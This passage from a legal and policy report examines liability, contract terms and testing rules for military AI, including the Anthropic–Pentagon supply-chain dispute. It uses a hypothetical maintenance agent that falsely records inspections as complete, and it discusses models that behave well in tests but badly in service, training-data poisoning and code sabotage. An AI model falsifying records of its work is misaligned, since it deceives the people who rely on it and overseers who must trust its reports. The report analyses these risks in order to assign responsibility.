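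The *Crown Proceedings (Armed Forces) Act 1987* ended section 10's bar on claims for future injuries, after ministers concluded that court awards had risen well above service benefits. The Defence Secretary can revive section 10 in a national emergency or for warlike operations abroad, but only for acts after the revival. No Defence Secretary had done so by 2013.

### Combat immunity

Judges separately recognize combat immunity, under which the armed forces owe no duty of care during active operations against an enemy. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Smith and others v The Ministry of Defence* (2013). In March 2003, during the advance on Basra in Iraq, a British tank crew mistook men on another British tank for the enemy and fired, killing Corporal Stephen Allbutt and another soldier. Allbutt's widow and two injured soldiers argued that the ministry should have fitted the tanks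 with devices that identify friendly vehicles and trained the crews better. They did not criticize the crew that fired.

The ministry argued that combat immunity should cover anything that led to a death in combat. The court refused, by four votes to three, to extend it to decisions made before the fighting. Lord Hope wrote that people who train soldiers or equip tanks have "time to think things through, to plan and to exercise judgment". A related claim concerned a soldier killed by a roadside bomb in a lightly armored Land Rover that lacked part of its electronic protection. The court also left that claim for trial, because local commanders might have made some of the decisions during active operations.

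The ruling let the claims proceed without finding the ministry liable. Lord Hope warned trial judges against imposing unrealistic duties, and thought claims would usually fail if they challenged high-level decisions closely tied to politics. On this view, a minister's decision to adopt AI would be hard to challenge, while it would be much easier to challenge a technical officer's decision to let an AI maintenance agent mark inspections as complete.

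Lord Mance, dissenting, predicted the "judicialisation of war". He doubted that courts could separate equipment from battlefield conduct, since judges hearing a claim about a missing device would also have to examine why the crew fired. The same difficulty would arise with an AI targeting tool, because the ministry could blame the officer who relied on it.

### Time limits for claims from overseas operations

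The UK Parliament responded to some of these worries by limiting how long claimants have to sue. A claimant normally has three years to sue over an injury or death, and a judge can allow more time. The *Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Act 2021* (2021) prevents judges from extending the period beyond six years for claims arising from operations abroad in which British forces faced attack or the threat of it. The six years run from the incident or from the date when the claimant knew enough to sue, whichever is later. The government's *Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Act 2021: Guidance* (2021) confirms that the limit applies to local civilians and contractors as well as soldiers.

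It protects only the Ministry of Defence, the Defence Secretary and members of the forces. A company that supplied the equipment is still subject to the ordinary rules, which let a judge allow a later claim. If a family learned soon after a crash that a model had falsified an inspection but waited eight years to sue, the family's claim against the ministry would be too late, but a judge could still allow one against the developer.

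### What a supplier can borrow from the Crown

British law has limited who can claim the Crown's privileges, as a case about Britain's nuclear tests shows. The Atomic Energy Authority ran tests on Christmas Island in the 1950s, and a lance-corporal named Pearce later blamed his illnesses on radiation there. *Pearce v Secretary of State for Defence* (1988) explains that the authority, though a public body doing the government's work, could not have relied on section 10 because the statute that created it denied it the Crown's privileges. The House of Lords let Pearce sue the Defence Secretary, who had taken over the authority's liabilities. Pearce then dropped the case because his advisers thought they could not prove that radiation had made him ill.

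In 2014 Lord Craig, a former head of the armed forces, proposed an amendment creating a power to revive section 10 for contractors. According to Hansard's *Defence Reform Bill Debate* (2014), he feared that courts would use hindsight to question old designs and ask why nobody had modified them. He also wanted better compensation for injured service members in return for any immunity. He withdrew the amendment after the minister replied.

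A contractor might still try to claim combat immunity. Lord Mance described it as covering the Crown's "officers, soldiers or agents", and a company repairing aircraft under fire could argue that it was such an agent. But he was dissenting, and the case involved no contractor. The majority also reasoned that the immunity is harder to justify for decisions made with time to think, which would count against a developer that trained its model in an office long before the operation.

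Patent law extends the government's protection to suppliers more clearly. In 1876 the Lords decided that the Crown's right to use inventions freely covered only its own factories and departments, which led to questions in Parliament about the supply of rifles (Hansard). Today a company can use a patented invention without the owner's consent if a government department authorizes it in writing, and the government pays the compensation. Vodafone relied on this rule for technology that gives emergency services priority on its phone network. Potter Clarkson's *Hollow Crown?* reports that this defence succeeded at trial but failed on appeal. In *IPCom v Vodafone* (2022), the Court of Appeal required authority to use the patent itself, or to do something that could not be done without infringing it. The Defence Secretary had intervened against the broader reading. US judges draw a similar distinction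 between ordering a result and ordering the feature that causes the harm.

For injury claims, a supplier's most useful right is to have the government share the damages. The 1947 Act lets a defendant claim a contribution from the Crown if both are at fault. If a British family recovered all its damages from a developer, the developer could ask the ministry to pay the share attributable to the officer who ignored the developer's warnings. In the United States, *Stencel* bars such a claim when the victim is a service member.

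### The new EU directive on defective products

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law written mainly for physical goods. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, and older products stay under the 1985 law. An AI model already on sale may come under the new rules if its developer changes it substantially.

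About a third of member states had published draft bills to implement the directive by June 2026, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a state misses the deadline, claimants must rely largely on its existing law, because a directive alone cannot impose duties on a private company. Judges must interpret that law to fit the directive where the law's wording allows. Northern Ireland also has to adopt the new rules, as CMS's *Transposition Time* notes. The rest of the United Kingdom keeps a statute based on the 1985 directive, and it is doubtful whether that statute treats software supplied on its own as a product.

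The new directive settles that point by defining software as a product, whether the customer installs it or reaches it through the cloud. Liability is strict, so careful testing is no defense if the model was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider how a product might behave if it continues to learn after release. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects introduced by updates under its control.

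Under the directive, anyone who suffers death, injury or medically recognized psychological harm can bring a claim, directly or through their family, whether or not they bought or used the product. The directive does not exclude soldiers or military products. Companies and armies cannot claim for their own losses, so an army that lost a helicopter would have to rely on its contract.

Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* lists access to evidence and rebuttable presumptions among the main procedural changes. They work in sequence:

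1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
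3. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to prove otherwise.

These rules could help a great deal in misalignment cases, since a family cannot inspect a model's weights or reconstruct its training. They help less when the important records belong to the army, because the duty to disclose falls on the parties to the lawsuit.

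A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect resulted from compliance with legal requirements. This defence resembles *Boyle* but is much narrower, because a contract specification is a term the supplier agreed to and ordinarily not a law it had to obey. A regulation that required the agent to close inspections without a human signature might qualify, but a general's request for a faster agent would not.

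Two other defenses may matter more to AI developers. The maker of a component can avoid liability if the defect came from the design of the larger product or the instructions of that product's manufacturer. A developer could use this defense against an integrator that misconfigured the agent. States may also keep a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time. That test depends on what was known in the field, so a developer cannot pass it by declining to test its own model, whereas the warning condition in *Boyle* covers only dangers the supplier actually knew about.

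### The AI Act's military exclusion

The EU's main AI law, the AI Act of 2024, sets safety duties that apply to companies before anyone is hurt. It does not cover AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. This exclusion reflects the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a system offered to both armies and hospitals must still meet the Act's requirements for its civilian uses. A military system also comes under the Act if an army later lends it to the police or a disaster relief agency. The exclusion refers to AI systems, and the Act sets separate duties for the general-purpose models inside them. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, including by trying to provoke failures, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A developer that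 sells such a model to European businesses still has these duties if it also sells the model to an army.

The Act probably would not require a developer to repeat the tests for a version built only for an army. This also affects lawsuits, because victims of a purely military system could not use a breach of the Act's safety rules to gain a presumption of defect, as victims of a civilian system could. They would need to use the other presumptions.

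Britain has no equivalent statute. Sari and Evans report that the section on ethics and law in the Ministry of Defence's detailed guidance on military AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. The law of armed conflict binds the state and does not oblige companies to make compliant products. Sari and Evans add that a system for scheduling vehicle maintenance is unlikely to raise any questions under that law.

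### The helicopter case in Britain

If a British unit had used the maintenance agent, both families could sue the Ministry of Defence over a training crash in Britain. The ministry would struggle to defend a skipped inspection as a high-level policy decision. The crew member's family, which *Feres* bars from suing the US government, could also claim under the armed forces' compensation scheme.

To win a negligence claim against the developer, the families would have to prove that it trained, tested or described the model carelessly. The military's approval would not defeat the claim, although the developer could argue that it reasonably relied on an expert customer. If the military had knowingly ordered the riskier version, the developer would have a strong *Boyle* defense in the United States. In Britain, the same facts would be evidence that the developer acted reasonably and a reason to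 make the ministry pay a larger share of the damages.

The foreign civilian's family could bring a claim in England too, though the court might apply the law of the country where the helicopter fell. The ministry would invoke combat immunity, which would be a fair argument if mechanics had been working under attack but a weak one if officials had set up the agent wrongly months before. The American exclusion for injuries abroad would bar the same claim against the US government.

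### The helicopter case in Germany

German law would be harsher on the suppliers, assuming that the new statute follows the directive and that the model reached the market after December 8. The families would not have to prove carelessness. They could argue that recording an inspection that never happened is an obvious malfunction, which would lead the court to presume a defect. The developer would probably blame the integrator for letting the agent close inspections. The families could answer that the model itself tended to invent completed work, and sue both companies. Meeting the army's specification would not help the developer of the altered model, because no law required the defect.

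Claims against the German state are more limited. The resident's family could sue it for an official's breach of duty, but the crew member's family would generally have to accept statutory benefits unless someone had caused the death intentionally. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the state's liability for officials' breaches of duty did not extend to armed operations abroad. The case concerned an air strike that a German officer ordered near Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2009. The foreign civilian's family would therefore have a better chance suing the developer. EU rules on choice of law might let the family rely on German product law if the army had acquired the model in Germany.

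The families would probably recover less than a successful American plaintiff. German courts can award lost financial support, but payments for grief are often around €10,000 for each close relative, and punitive damages are not available. A developer could lose this case in Germany and win it in the United States under *Boyle*. If that defense failed, however, an American jury could award more than a German court would.

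## Contract terms on how the military may use a model

In the United States, a supplier's defense often depends on what the government decided and what it left to the company. Much of the evidence for this will be in the contract. The Pentagon buys AI through three main kinds of agreement, which differ in how far the law supplies terms on points the parties have not settled.

An ordinary procurement contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation and the Pentagon's supplement to it. Standard clauses let officials order changes, inspect the work, examine certain costs and end the contract for the government's convenience. If the two sides disagree, the supplier usually has to keep working and claim money later under the Contract Disputes Act (Tillipman, *Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026).

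In a commercial purchase, the government buys something the company already sells to the public. Officials generally accept the seller's customary software license unless it conflicts with federal law or the agency's needs. They give up most review of the seller's costs, usually rely on its own quality checks, and cannot change the terms without its consent. A developer's usage policy can become part of the contract through the license.

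An other transaction agreement is exempt from most of these rules. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply, nor do the usual requirements on competition and cost accounting. The parties have to write their own terms on inspection, disputes and termination. According to Tillipman, Anthropic's two-year prototype deal of July 2025 was an other transaction agreement.

The developer may also have no direct contract with the military for a particular use. Claude, for example, reached the Maven system through Palantir. In such cases, a private agreement between the integrator and the developer may set the limits on use.

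### The January 2026 strategy memo

The Department of War (2026) set out its current policy in an AI strategy memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to faster adoption, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but did not define alignment.

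The department was also to choose models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Its acquisition chief had 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The department had asked Anthropic for similar terms before the memo, in fall 2025, during talks about GenAI.mil. Hegseth then required such terms of all AI suppliers.

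### Whether "any lawful use" is now a standard clause

It is department policy and appears in at least some agreements, but no standard defense clause seems to be public. An undated LexBlog note said the planned wording had not yet been released. *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* reports that the department has been rewriting its procurement supplement since December 2025, first through temporary changes effective in February and then through formal rulemaking. That process could produce a permanent AI clause.

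OpenAI's agreement for classified networks permits "all lawful purposes" but adds conditions. Google and xAI made similar deals, but The Intercept had not yet received their classified-network documents when it published its contract records. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the three companies accepted the same wording.

More is known about an AI clause for civilian agencies that the General Services Administration, which runs many of the government's shared purchasing contracts, drafted in February, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026) reports that suppliers would have to grant an irrevocable license for any lawful government purpose during the contract. Tillipman adds that the draft would bar a system from refusing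 analyses because of its supplier's policies. That goes beyond permission to use a model, because a developer might have to retrain the model to comply.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Anthropic dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

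When the department asked for "all lawful uses", Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

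On February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

### The supply chain designation

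On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Formal designations under two statutes followed in early March.

The first statute, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Government lawyers later described the designation under the 2010 statute as much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. They told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for their other customers and to write some military software under a general license (*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department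 of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*).

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law on March 26. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The Pentagon denied Anthropic's request for reconsideration in June, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026).

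### Conflicting rulings

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused the 2010 statute. The department could choose any AI vendor, but it could not impose penalties this broad.

Much of her reasoning concerned how the technology works. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, and could not see what users asked. To update Claude, the company had to supply a whole new model, which the department and its cloud providers tested before approving. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on its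 lack of trust in the company.

Lin doubted that this distrust explained the designation. Michael had emailed Amodei on March 4, a day after Hegseth signed it, to say the two sides were "very close". By April, the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

The ruling did not restore Anthropic's position, because the other designation still stood. The Washington Examiner reported Michael's announcement that the company was still designated a risk in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

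On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorized work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. It also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's support for AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over what the 2018 law counts as a supply chain risk (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

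The two courts disagree less about the technology than their results suggest. A developer that cannot change a deployed model still decides how the next one will behave. Lin thought that every developer posed this risk and that the military's testing addressed it, while Katsas deferred to the department's judgment about this developer. Testing may address the risk less fully than Lin suggested, because a model can behave well in tests and badly in service, whether or not its developer intended it.

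On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and Axios also expected an appeal against the August decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

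### Elected officials and unreliable models

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials, rather than a company, should decide how the military uses a model. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress writes the laws that limit them. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, added that commanders cannot plan around an essential system if its vendor reserves control over lawful uses. Michael also said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if the military called for permission in real time.

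The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in the disputed uses, namely mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (WFMD). If that is true, the dispute was more about who would interpret the rules in a hard case than about any planned operation.

Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions. He presented the limits as a manufacturer's advice about its product, based on how Claude behaved in training and tests. This argument is strong on autonomous weapons, because the developer may know failure rates that a general does not, and the government's democratic authority does not affect how accurate a model is. The argument is weaker on surveillance, because part of Anthropic's objection there was that the law allows too much, which is ordinarily a question for Congress.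 But declining to sell a product for some purpose is different from deciding what the military may do, and Amodei had offered to help the department move to another supplier.

### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The company says its technology may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions. These limits resemble Anthropic's, but the published wording refers to existing laws and Pentagon policies instead of imposing separate bans. OpenAI says the wording refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed.

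After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced further terms on March 2. Under these terms, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons", consistent with applicable laws, and intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use it. Tillipman points out that the word "intentionally" could mean the ban doesn't cover information about Americans that the system collects while doing something else.

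Besides these promises, OpenAI runs the safeguards around its cloud model, which it says lets it check for itself whether users are crossing its limits. It also has staff with security clearances involved, and its contract allows engineers to work in "warfighting support settings". The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on system oversight. The Google and xAI documents that The Intercept obtained contain no such section.

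It is unclear what happens if a safeguard blocks a lawful request. Hegseth's memo suggests that the military would want the safeguard removed, as do disputed documents obtained by The Intercept, which indicate that the department asked OpenAI to minimize its model's refusals. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped that good models would persuade the government to tolerate the safeguards, but expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer whatever the Pentagon wanted.

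### Regulation by contract

Tillipman calls this way of governing military AI "regulation by contract". These agreements bind only the companies and officials who signed them, unlike a statute, which applies to everyone and which Congress debates in public. The parties can amend them privately and quickly, as OpenAI did within days. The public often cannot see an agreement's full text or even learn what type of agreement it is.

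Enforcement is also weak. The government acts on its own interpretation of the law, and a supplier that disagrees can usually seek a remedy only afterwards. Ending the contract would not undo a prohibited use. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that officials would have used government powers to keep Claude running if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it during the Iran campaign. Technical safeguards can stop a prohibited use as it happens, but only while the government allows them.

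Tillipman acknowledges that existing law, including the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, restrains the military whatever the contracts say. She worries that private negotiations are settling how those laws apply to new AI abilities. The Anthropic dispute supports her concern. When Anthropic insisted on a limit, the Pentagon turned to other companies, and neither court had to decide whether the military should use AI for the two disputed purposes. Contracts can still be useful for matters specific to one product, such as its known faults, which Congress could not write into a statute for every new model.

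### How control affects responsibility

A supplier that sets no limits on use and has no role after delivery can say that the government made every later decision. In a lawsuit over a mistaken strike, that would support the argument under *Hencely* that the suit challenges the military's own conduct. It would be little help against a claim about how the developer trained the model.

Claude Gov was close to this arrangement despite its two restrictions. The department tested and approved a fixed version, which is better evidence for the *Boyle* defense than approval of a model that its developer keeps changing. The tests would still have to cover the relevant feature. In the helicopter case, a developer with no access also could not notice the false entries and warn other units.

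Suppose instead that the developer ran safeguards on the agent and had an engineer working with the unit. If the engineer saw the agent closing inspections that nobody had carried out and didn't report it, the families could sue over that silence as well as the model's design. A company that takes on a safety task can be liable for doing it carelessly, particularly if others rely on it. The developer's position would be closer to that of Fluor, which was supposed to escort the bomber at Bagram, than to that of a distant manufacturer. The safeguards alone would expose the developer to less liability if they screened only for surveillance and weapons use, because nobody would have relied on them to check maintenance records.

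The engineer could also be the developer's best witness. If the engineer reported the false entries and the commander ordered the unit to keep flying, the developer could show that it had warned the military, which accepted the risk. But if the engineer told only colleagues at the company, the developer would know of a danger unknown to the Army and could lose the *Boyle* defense.

Limits on use can also serve as warnings. In a January email, Amodei told Michael that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". If Anthropic had then dropped its limit on autonomous weapons and such a weapon had killed the wrong people, the email would have helped the company prove that the government knew of the danger. The victims' families would have cited the same email to show that Anthropic sold the model for a use it believed the model could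 not handle.

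## Testing and disclosure required by defense procurement rules

Anthropic told the Pentagon about Claude's weaknesses during a negotiation, not because a rule required it to. Federal rules call for some testing and disclosure of military AI, but they are spread across several statutes, policies and contract clauses. Some bind only the government's own staff, and a supplier has to follow those only if its contract says so. The rules were written mostly to address weapon failures, hackers or political bias, so they only partly cover misalignment.

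The main rules compare as follows. LLM stands for large language model, the type of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Who checks | After a breach | Does it reach misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon offices developing autonomous weapons | Realistic testing and, for many weapons, senior review | Military testers and senior officials | Officials can refuse approval | Yes, if it could cause an unintended attack |
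| Operational testing law | Major weapons programs | Field tests before full production | An independent Pentagon office | Full production has to wait | Only if it shows up in the tests |
| 2026 defense act, sections 1512 and 1513 | The Pentagon, then suppliers through their contracts | Security policy and security standards for AI | The Pentagon | Contract remedies, once the standards are in contracts | Mainly tampering by people |
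| 2026 defense act, section 1533 | The Pentagon | A common method of assessing models | A team from several offices | Depends on the method, due in 2027 | Not yet settled |
| September 2026 software instruction | Pentagon offices and software teams | Review of AI-written code, benchmarks, monitoring | The office responsible for the software | Software teams remain accountable | Yes, for harmful code |
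| White House memo M-26-04 | Agencies, and LLM vendors through their contracts | System cards, usage policies and other documents | The buying agency | Termination if the vendor will not fix a violation | False answers, but not false records in general |
| General Services Administration clause | Companies selling LLMs through its contracts | Notice of weaker safeguards, access for government tests | The government customer | Suspension or termination | Partly |

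### Autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions and test it again after changes to check that its safety features still work. Senior officials must also approve many of these weapons twice, before formal development and before the military fields them. The directive exempts some defensive systems from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when the military has an urgent need.

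*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, lists the directive among the policies for high-risk national security AI. Congress included a policy on autonomous weapons waivers in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets defense policy. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, considers the waiver policy one of the act's notable provisions.

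One of the directive's main aims is to prevent "unintended engagements", in which a weapon attacks people or things its operators did not mean to target. This covers misalignment in principle, because the reason for the mistake does not matter, but testers would still have to find the problem.

Much of what frontier models do for the military also falls outside the senior review. If a model recommends a target and an officer approves the strike, the weapon is not autonomous in the directive's sense, and an AI agent used for maintenance is not a weapon. The directive is department policy, so the board that Hegseth created to remove "blockers" could in principle waive parts of it that no statute requires.

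### Operational testing and AI assurance

Congress requires operational tests for major weapons programs. Typical military users try the system in conditions as close to combat as possible, and the supplier's employees generally cannot run the tests. Full production cannot begin until the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports the results. In December 2024, the Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

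These tests give the government evidence that does not depend on the supplier's claims. But a subscription to a frontier model is not a major weapons program, so the office that buys it largely decides how carefully to test it.

After the 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon's AI office whether it had vetted the four companies' models. An official replied that the department would assess risks and opportunities while building prototypes, and declined to say more. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's joint AI center, thought the office should at least have said it was working with the companies on their testing. He wanted the government to see the companies' internal results and be able to run its own tests.

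Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told DefenseScoop that proper evaluation normally takes much longer than these awards had allowed, and noted that the Pentagon had recently cut the operational testing office by half. She accepted that some experimental contracts might not need such evaluation, but thought these did because the Pentagon had announced them as a way to address critical national security challenges.

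Hegseth's goal of getting new models to the military within 30 days of release leaves even less time for testing. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the January 2026 strategy, argues that officials are gaining power to waive rules while retirements, buyouts and layoffs reduce the staff who would judge whether a waiver is wise. Losing these staff is a serious problem for AI models, because only people who understand a test can tell what the military loses by skipping it.

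The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, call for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. A military unit would need both abilities if its model were misaligned. In December 2025, Vought still referred agencies to the Pentagon's Responsible AI strategy, which puts these principles into practice. But the principles are addressed to the Pentagon, and they do not by themselves oblige a supplier to run a particular test or report a bad result.

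### Security standards for models

The 2026 defense act is more specific about protecting AI from attack. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days from December 18, 2025, to write a security policy for its AI systems, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws. The Pentagon also had to report to Congress by August 31, 2026. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* says the report had to cover current practices, gaps and commercial products for runtime security, which protect an AI system while it operates. Such products might also catch a misaligned agent if they monitor what the agent does as well as who is using it.

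Section 1513 matters more to suppliers. It requires the Pentagon to develop standards for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it buys. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the Pentagon must then add the standards to its procurement rules and to the program that certifies contractors' cybersecurity. The standards are meant to apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon, so they could cover every supplier in the helicopter case. The Pentagon must weigh the costs of its requirements against their benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

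Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had pushed for the provision, says in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the provision addresses threats such as model theft and poisoned training data. Poisoning means planting material in the data so that the model learns what an attacker wants. For example, an attacker could teach a maintenance model to ignore cracks in one type of rotor blade.

The standards could therefore deal with a hidden aim that somebody deliberately put into a model, but they would do much less about one that developed during ordinary training. A developer could guard its servers perfectly, vet all its employees and keep its training data clean, and still produce a model that lies about finishing its work.

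The act's strictest rules concern where models come from. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from buying or using AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer and certain countries, including China and Russia, although the secretary can grant waivers case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes both this ban and section 1533, which requires a team from several Pentagon offices to develop a department-wide method for assessing AI models.

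Section 1533 is the best opportunity in current law to make tests for misalignment routine. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives deadlines of June 2026 for the team and June 2027 for the method, which must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and principles for ethical use. The testing procedures could easily include checks for deception, but the team could also satisfy that list by measuring only accuracy and resistance to hackers.

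### AI-written software

The Pentagon's instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on September 8, 2026. It encourages the department's software teams to use AI but directs them to treat code from an AI model as "unverified input", according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). The code must go through the same reviews and security tests as code that people write. A human must also approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety.

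The instruction is mainly about ordinary bugs and security flaws, but its approach is also a sensible way to handle misalignment, because a reviewer does not need to know whether a model inserted a weakness by mistake or on purpose. The approach still depends on reviewers finding the weakness, which gets harder as models write more code and reviewers have less time for each change.

Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. If a developer later reported that one version of its model had sabotaged code, the military could look up which programs that version had worked on, whereas without the record it might have to search all its software.

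Besides covering code, the instruction requires the responsible office to identify the risks of each AI-enabled capability, check performance benchmarks before deployment and keep monitoring them in use. These duties might well apply to the helicopter maintenance agent. They could also help the resident's family sue the government, because the discretionary function exception would not protect an official who skipped a required step, such as human approval of a safety-critical change.

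### Truthful and neutral models

The July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" set two principles for the large language models that agencies buy. Models must answer factual questions truthfully and state when an answer is uncertain, and they must not favor ideological positions. In memo M-26-04, Office of Management and Budget director Russell Vought told agencies how to write these principles into contracts.

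At a minimum, agencies have to ask vendors for four things:

- the model's acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which often summarizes training, known risks and test scores;
- guides and other resources for users; and
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency can ask for more if it thinks its planned use requires it. The extra items include the model's built-in instructions, the kinds of output its filters block, the results of bias tests, and scores for honesty or accuracy on clear and ambiguous questions. A vendor that did not develop the model may have to disclose any controls it added. The memo advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

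Agencies should make the relevant requirements material to payment, and they can terminate the contract for default if a vendor violates the principles and refuses to fix the problem. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

M-26-04 binds the military departments. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply its requirements to them where practicable. Under federal law, these include classified systems and those used for intelligence, weapons or the command of forces. Systems for routine business, including payroll and logistics, are generally not included. M-26-04 therefore probably covers GenAI.mil's everyday unclassified work, while OpenAI's service on classified networks is exempt. The maintenance agent's status is less clear. It looks like a logistics tool, but the Army could argue that keeping combat helicopters ready is critical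 to its military mission.

Even where it applies, the memo only partly covers deception. If an officer asked the maintenance agent whether a part had passed inspection and the agent falsely said yes, the answer would violate the requirement to be truthful. The case is less clear if nobody asked and the agent wrote a false entry in the log, because the principle covers answers to "user prompts seeking factual information or analysis".

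### The Pentagon's October templates

On October 20, 2026, seven months after the White House deadline for agencies to update their procurement policies, the Pentagon's contracting chief, John Tenaglia, sent guidance to the armed services and defense agencies. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes its three templates:

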